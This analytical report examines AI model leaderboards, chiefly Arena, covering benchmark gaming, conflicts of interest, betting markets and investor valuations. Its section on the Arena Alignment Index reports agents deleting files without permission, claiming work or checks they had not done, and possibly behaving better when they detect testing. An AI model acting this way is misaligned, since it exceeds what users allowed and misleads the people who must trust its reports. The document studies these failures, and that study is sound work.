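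Outsiders had raised doubts earlier. In May 2025, Reiter wrote in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that he suspected OpenAI had filtered the original benchmark in the way that most favoured its own models. He also cited the researcher Alejandro Cuadron, who got much lower scores for OpenAI's o1 model than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI's later findings about flawed problems and memorized answers don't settle either accusation. OpenAI took 18 months from the launch to withdraw its support, although it had written the benchmark's rules and had access to all the answers.

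SWE-bench Verified lost some standing but remained in use. OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting it and to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which it had found less evidence of memorization. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones its rivals use. The research group Epoch AI kept SWE-bench Verified on its site and upgraded its testing software for it that same month, but now labels it "Flawed" (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

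### A reported attempt to climb the web development board

Tuning a model for a particular ranking doesn't guarantee a high rank. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors had worked to raise the coding rank of Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to AI CERTs' summary of the report, workers on a Scale AI platform allegedly supplied prompts resembling those on Arena's web development board, where people compare websites built by two anonymous models. Critics warned that this could fit a model too closely to one test. Arena's chief executive replied that collecting data through contractors was a normal part of developing a model.

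On 29 December 2025, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* had 82,171 votes on 33 models, and none of the top nine came from xAI. If the aim was a lasting place near the top, xAI had not achieved it by then. This doesn't show that the training failed, since Grok may have risen for a while and then fallen behind newer models. Grok may also have become better at building websites, in which case it would deserve a higher rank. To distinguish real improvement from tuning to Arena's voters, someone would have to test the model before and after the training, both on Arena and on web projects from elsewhere.

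### Whether authority fell when validity failed

Arena's continued growth after the Maverick affair doesn't necessarily show that people relied on it for reasons other than how well it measured models. Arena had published the released model's rank within a week, so users could reasonably see the affair as one bad entry rather than proof that the whole ranking was wrong. They also had few good alternatives. Willison explained Arena's reputation by saying that "all of the other ones suck".

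After the audit came out, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested OpenRouter's ranking as an alternative to Arena. OpenRouter is a service through which software developers use many companies' models, and it ranks the models by how much text they process. Willison noted that in late April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led OpenRouter's monthly ranking but was 20th on Arena. Developers who pay for a model have a reason to choose carefully, but a single large customer can move this ranking, and a model can rise because it is cheap. The ranking therefore measures something different from Arena and could not simply replace it.

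The Open LLM Leaderboard and SWE-bench Verified are evidence that leaderboards and benchmarks can lose authority, but in both cases an influential organization started the decline. Hugging Face closed the Open LLM Leaderboard, and OpenAI withdrew from SWE-bench Verified, which it had created. This would be expected if laboratories use a benchmark because their rivals do, since it is easier for them to leave once a prominent laboratory has explained why it is leaving and named a replacement. Arena has less reason to make such an announcement about itself, because its business depends on demand for its evaluations.

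These cases don't show how often high ranks are misleading. They became known partly because they were unusually easy to check. Meta had disclosed the experimental version and let people download the released version, and OpenAI could compare models' answers with the original fixes. If a company quietly gave Arena a friendlier version of a proprietary model, it might go unnoticed. The many models whose ranks were about right don't get news coverage.

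A fairer test would include every leaderboard above a certain size, whether or not it had a scandal. Researchers could then record each published flaw and compare submissions and visits in the following months with those on similar leaderboards with no published flaws. They would also need to record whether the operator fixed the flaw, since people who return to a repaired ranking are not ignoring the evidence.

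## Evidence that the press, investors, bettors and buyers act on rankings

A model's rank has consequences only if someone treats the model differently because of it. This is hard to observe, because a buyer who picks the top model on Arena has probably also tried it, read its other scores and asked colleagues. The best evidence would be a decision that a different rank would have changed. Much of the evidence shows only that people know a ranking and mention it.

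### Launches, press coverage and government decisions

According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, as Meta did with Llama 4. Providers choose flattering results to announce. Their announcements show that they expect rankings to impress customers and reporters, but not whether rankings actually do.

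Reporters also describe the ranking as important. Roof and Drew called it "widely cited" in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, and The Next Web called it the "de facto scorecard" for leading models. These descriptions are good evidence that Arena is famous, but they do little to show that a higher rank brings a model more coverage or more favorable coverage, because a strong model would get attention anyway.

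Near ties would allow a better test. When two new models are 2 points apart and each score has a margin of error of 5 points, chance largely decides which one Arena lists first. If the model listed first regularly got more coverage than the one listed second, the rank itself would probably be the cause.

The South Korean government used a ranking, though not Arena's, in a competition between companies building Korean foundation models. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) reported that the second round drew on Artificial Analysis's index of standard tests. Motif 3, from Motif Technologies, had the highest index score of the entrants, 47 points, but was eliminated on the overall assessment. Its score set off an argument about "benchmaxing", or tuning a model for benchmarks instead of improving it in general.

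The index then lost some credibility for a different reason. In September 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which put Astra joint fifth out of 202 models. Many users thought Astra was much better at long tasks and at using computers, as did OpenAI's president, who had a commercial interest in the model. The mismatch raised questions about how the government should judge the third round, and Choi Byung-ho, an AI researcher at Korea University, warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks. The Korean case shows that a ranking can become part of an official decision without determining it, and that officials come under pressure when the ranking looks wrong.

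### Bets on the "best AI model"

Polymarket is a website where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a future event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In one of its markets, people bet on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* lists $5 million in volume, 127,002 transactions and 7,380 traders.

The rules of that market defined "best" entirely by Arena:

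1. At noon Eastern time on 30 June, check the ranks on Arena's text leaderboard, with style control off.
2. If models share the top rank, compare their Arena scores, including any unrounded figures.
3. If they are still tied, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins.

The market used scores without style control, so voters' preference for long and heavily formatted answers had its full effect on the result. A company could lead the ranking with style control and still lose in the market.

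These markets have grown. Polymarket Explorer shows $347,000 in volume and 898 traders for a contract on the August 2025 ranking, while the June 2026 contract on Anthropic alone reached $1.95 million in volume. Volume counts every trade, including resales of the same contract, so the amount at stake at any moment is smaller.

A bettor could profit by changing the ranking. When the market put Anthropic's chance of being on top at noon on 30 June at 93%, a bet against it cost about 7 cents. Someone who spent $5,000 at that price would have collected about $71,000 if another company had been on top at that time. The change needed to last only until someone checked the table. In simulated attacks, such a change took hundreds or thousands of votes.

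Bettors can also profit without manipulating the votes. A provider's employee may know how a private variant has scored, or when the company plans to release it, and could bet before the public finds out. These motives don't show that anyone has acted on them. The developers said they knew of no manipulation, but they said so nearly a year and a half before the June 2026 market closed.

Here the rules make payouts depend on rank, but this is little evidence of trust in Arena. A bettor only has to predict the ranking, and can make money while thinking it worthless. Polymarket needed a public number that would settle disputes, much as laboratories need a benchmark on which their rivals have scores. A ranking can meet that need without being valid. However, people who see only the odds may take them as a forecast of which company will actually have the best model.

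### What Arena's investors paid for

Arena began as a side project at the University of California, Berkeley, supported by volunteers, grants and sponsors. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, and 18 months later investors valued it at $3.1 billion.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $0.6 billion | No paid evaluation service yet |
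| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | None | No new valuation | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

The first valuation follows from a Reuters report that the company's value tripled in the roughly eight months to January. The October figures come from Arena and from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualized revenue is a recent period's revenue projected over a full year. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if they ran fewer evaluations.

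Arena used participation to explain its value when it announced its January funding round. It said that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year and had cast 50 million votes, and that AI laboratories trusted it as a "gold-standard" (LMArena, 2026). One of the two lead investors was UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money.

Published vote counts are hard to compare. For June 2026, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports 82 million votes, while The Next Web reports "more than 10 million" comparisons. The two may be counting different things, so investors who treat votes as a sign of value need to know what each figure includes.

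Investors also valued Arena as a source of data. In LMArena's announcement of its first large funding round, Bucky Moore of the venture firm Lightspeed said the company was building "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" and that leading laboratories depended on it to improve their products. Felicis, the other lead investor in January, calls Arena both a benchmark and a "data source". They may have invested as much for its revenue as for its fame. Arena was worth about 57 times its annualized revenue in January and at most 31 times in October, so its revenue grew faster than its valuation.

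This is strong evidence that a popular leaderboard can attract capital for itself, but it doesn't show that investors fund AI developers because of their ranks, as the last link of the loop requires. An investor considering a developer can usually see its sales and costs, and may have little use for a ranking based on votes.

Arena's only direct rival, a crowd-voting company called Yupp, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Any laboratory that wants many public votes now has little choice but to use Arena. Arena's position could reflect cumulative advantage or simply a better product.

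### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Most of the companies near the top of Arena's table are also the kind of customers it needs. Since September 2025 it has sold AI Evaluations, a service that analyses models' performance using data from its voters. In *LMArena*, a profile for investors, Zhang (2025) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among its main customers. Zhang also lists as a benefit that a laboratory can use Arena to choose among "dozens of internal options" before a release, a practice that Singh and colleagues' audit criticized.

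Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and since the 1970s the borrowers have paid for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. Issuers could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and publish only the best rating. An AI provider does something similar when it privately tests ten variants of a model on a single leaderboard and releases only the highest scorer.

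The comparison with rating agencies has limits, some of which favour Arena. Its income comes from its evaluation service, not from places in the public table. An agency's rating depends on its analysts' judgment, whereas an Arena score comes from votes and a published formula, so Arena could favour a customer only through its rules, its choice of battles or its handling of the votes. Agencies also had to worry that an unhappy issuer would go to a competitor, but with Yupp gone, a provider that dislikes its Arena rank has no similar site to go to.

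Unlike the large rating agencies, which regulators inspect, Arena writes and enforces its own rules. Sacra points out that Arena's income depends on how much its customers test. If the paid service includes tests of private variants, the cap on variants that Singh and colleagues recommended would cost Arena money.

Arena defends its neutrality mostly by pointing to its openness. In its current policy, it cites its published ranking code, academic papers and public log of changes, and argues that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". But it releases only a fraction of its data. An outsider can check that the code turns the released votes into the right scores, but not that Arena treated the unreleased votes fairly. The policy gives all providers the same listing rules and doesn't mention payment. A rule separating the sales staff from the people who run the rankings,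 and a public list of paying customers, would address the conflict of interest more directly.

Self-interest is a better argument for Arena's neutrality, because its business depends on its credibility, which a scandal over bought ranks could destroy. Zhang considers perceived neutrality both one of the company's main defences against competitors and "an ongoing challenge". Arena therefore has a strong reason to avoid open favouritism, but less reason to avoid practices that help big customers and that few readers notice.

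Arena also promotes its own products, including Max, a router that sends each task to whichever model suits it. Arena advertises Max by its performance on Arena's own agent leaderboard, at a cost 37% lower than that of the top models. No outside company can fully check such a result, because Arena runs both the product and the test.

In October 2026 Arena also showed that its data can improve a model's ranking. Its researchers further trained FLUX.2-dev, an image model, using 5 million Arena votes and written scoring criteria. The new version reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. Another image model, Ideogram 4, passed every publicly listed open-source model after the same training.

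Singh and colleagues' training experiment used an AI judge instead of Arena's voters. Arena's experiment fills part of that gap because people cast the votes, and the models trained on Arena's data did very well. But the experiment covered images, not text, and the written criteria contributed to the gain, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the votes alone. The trained models' images may also really be better. Still, a company that controls data of this kind has considerable power over who rises in its rankings, and how it shares the data matters as much as how it counts votes.

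### The alignment ranking

On the day it announced its October funding, Arena launched a ranking of how well AI models do what people intend, called the Arena Alignment Index. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in Agent Mode, where people give a model a task and let it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index looks for three kinds of misbehaviour:

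- taking actions that the user didn't ask for
- attributing statements or facts to the wrong source
- claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

Several OpenAI models were near the top of the initial list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but even leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run.

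The index is one of Arena's agent rankings, which don't use battles. As Arena (2026) explains, its system assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens, such as whether the user approves the result. For an outcome Y, the effect of using model a is

effect of a = E[Y | a] − (1/K) Σ_b E[Y | b]

where K is the number of models and the second term is the average result across all of them. If 4% of model a's sessions ended in a false claim, compared with an average of 6%, its effect would be a reduction of 2 percentage points. Random assignment prevents a model from looking bad just because its users bring it harder tasks. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that the ranking reflects the current models and tasks.

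Randomization can't show whether Arena has labelled the sessions correctly. If an agent deletes a temporary file that it made, readers might disagree about whether it was tidying up or acting without permission. An AI model that does the labelling may also be too lenient towards other AI models. In September 2026, Arena's researchers found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

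To validate the index, Arena would need people to label a sample of sessions without knowing which model produced them, and compare their labels with its own. It would also help to know whether models with good scores behave better elsewhere. Arena's only research post between the launch and mid-November was about a different subject, using AI agents to test software.

A separate alignment leaderboard, *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, has had a check of this kind. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), the paper behind it, tested 24 models on 904 written scenarios covering 37 behaviours and compared the AI judge's scores with those of people. It also found that one general factor explained much of the variation between models, which gives some support to ranking them by a single overall score. But the scenarios are artificial, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being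 tested. Arena's sessions come from people doing real work, so they should be less likely to look like tests.

The sample size also limits what the index can show. Its 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. If a model misbehaves in 2% of its sessions, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, so neighbouring models will often be impossible to separate. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, such as wiping a company's database, would have only about a 28% chance of appearing in a model's sample.

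The press covered the index within a day and reported the positions of particular models. A new ranking from an unknown group would probably have waited longer for coverage. Arena had become famous by measuring which answers people prefer, and that fame gave it an audience for a claim about something quite different.

### How buyers and developers choose models

Arena now advises buyers directly. Its *Coding Index* (2026) picks three models for different budgets, based on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models up to 22 November.

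| Arena's label | Model and setting | Index | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | $33.11 |
| Daily Driver | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | $2.17 |
| Efficient | GPT-6.1 Terra (Medium) | 1,190 | $0.22 |

These picks are more useful to a buyer than a rank alone because they include prices, but they still depend on how Arena combines its signals. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the overall index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores slightly higher on task completion alone (1,346 to 1,338), and a median task costs $8.38. A company that mainly wants finished work could reasonably choose Sonnet and save three-quarters of the money. This doesn't show how many companies follow Arena's advice.

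Many companies test models themselves. Zhang cites a 2024 survey by Scale AI in which 72% of businesses developing AI systems ran their own evaluations, though Scale sells evaluations and the figure is old for this field. Public rankings could still matter a great deal to companies that run their own tests. A company might test only the top three models on Arena and never try the tenth, however well it would have done. Popularity had a similar effect on which songs people tried in the music-market experiment.

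Researchers can look for an effect of rank on use by comparing rankings with how much people use each model. *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a short analysis run by a machine, compared 26 models' scores on Artificial Analysis's index with the amount of text they processed on OpenRouter over 30 days in October and early November 2026.

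The analysis found no detectable relation between models' index scores and their use. GLM-5.3-Flash was the most used model, with 55.1 trillion tokens, although its score of 27.8 was below the median. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58.4, and was fifth in use with 26.9 trillion. GPT-6 Astra was second on the index and 20th in use.

The data are too thin to support the analysis's conclusion that a model's score does not predict its use. Its main estimate for a model with ten more points ranges from half as much use to about one and a half times as much. After an adjustment for price, the range is from about half to more than three times as much, which includes a strong effect of benchmark scores on use.

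The choice of models may also have hidden an effect. Artificial Analysis had scored 36 of the models on OpenRouter, but the analysis kept only the 26 that had been among the 50 most used on at least one day. A model with a low score gets into that group only if it attracts users for another reason, such as a low price. Leaving out the low-scoring models that few people used makes scores look less important than they are.

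OpenRouter's totals are also an imperfect measure of choice. One large customer can move them, and they omit purchases that large customers may make directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The analysis was meant to use Arena's scores, but they could not be found in a convenient form, so it provides no direct evidence about Arena. However, Arena had announced in April 2026 that it was releasing the entire history of its leaderboards as a public dataset. Researchers could match that history with OpenRouter's daily figures to study models that narrowly gained or lost first place. If use of a model rose after it moved ahead by a point or two, with no change in the model or its price, buyers would probably be responding to the rank. Without such a result, the evidence that Arena's ranks influence buyers remains weak.
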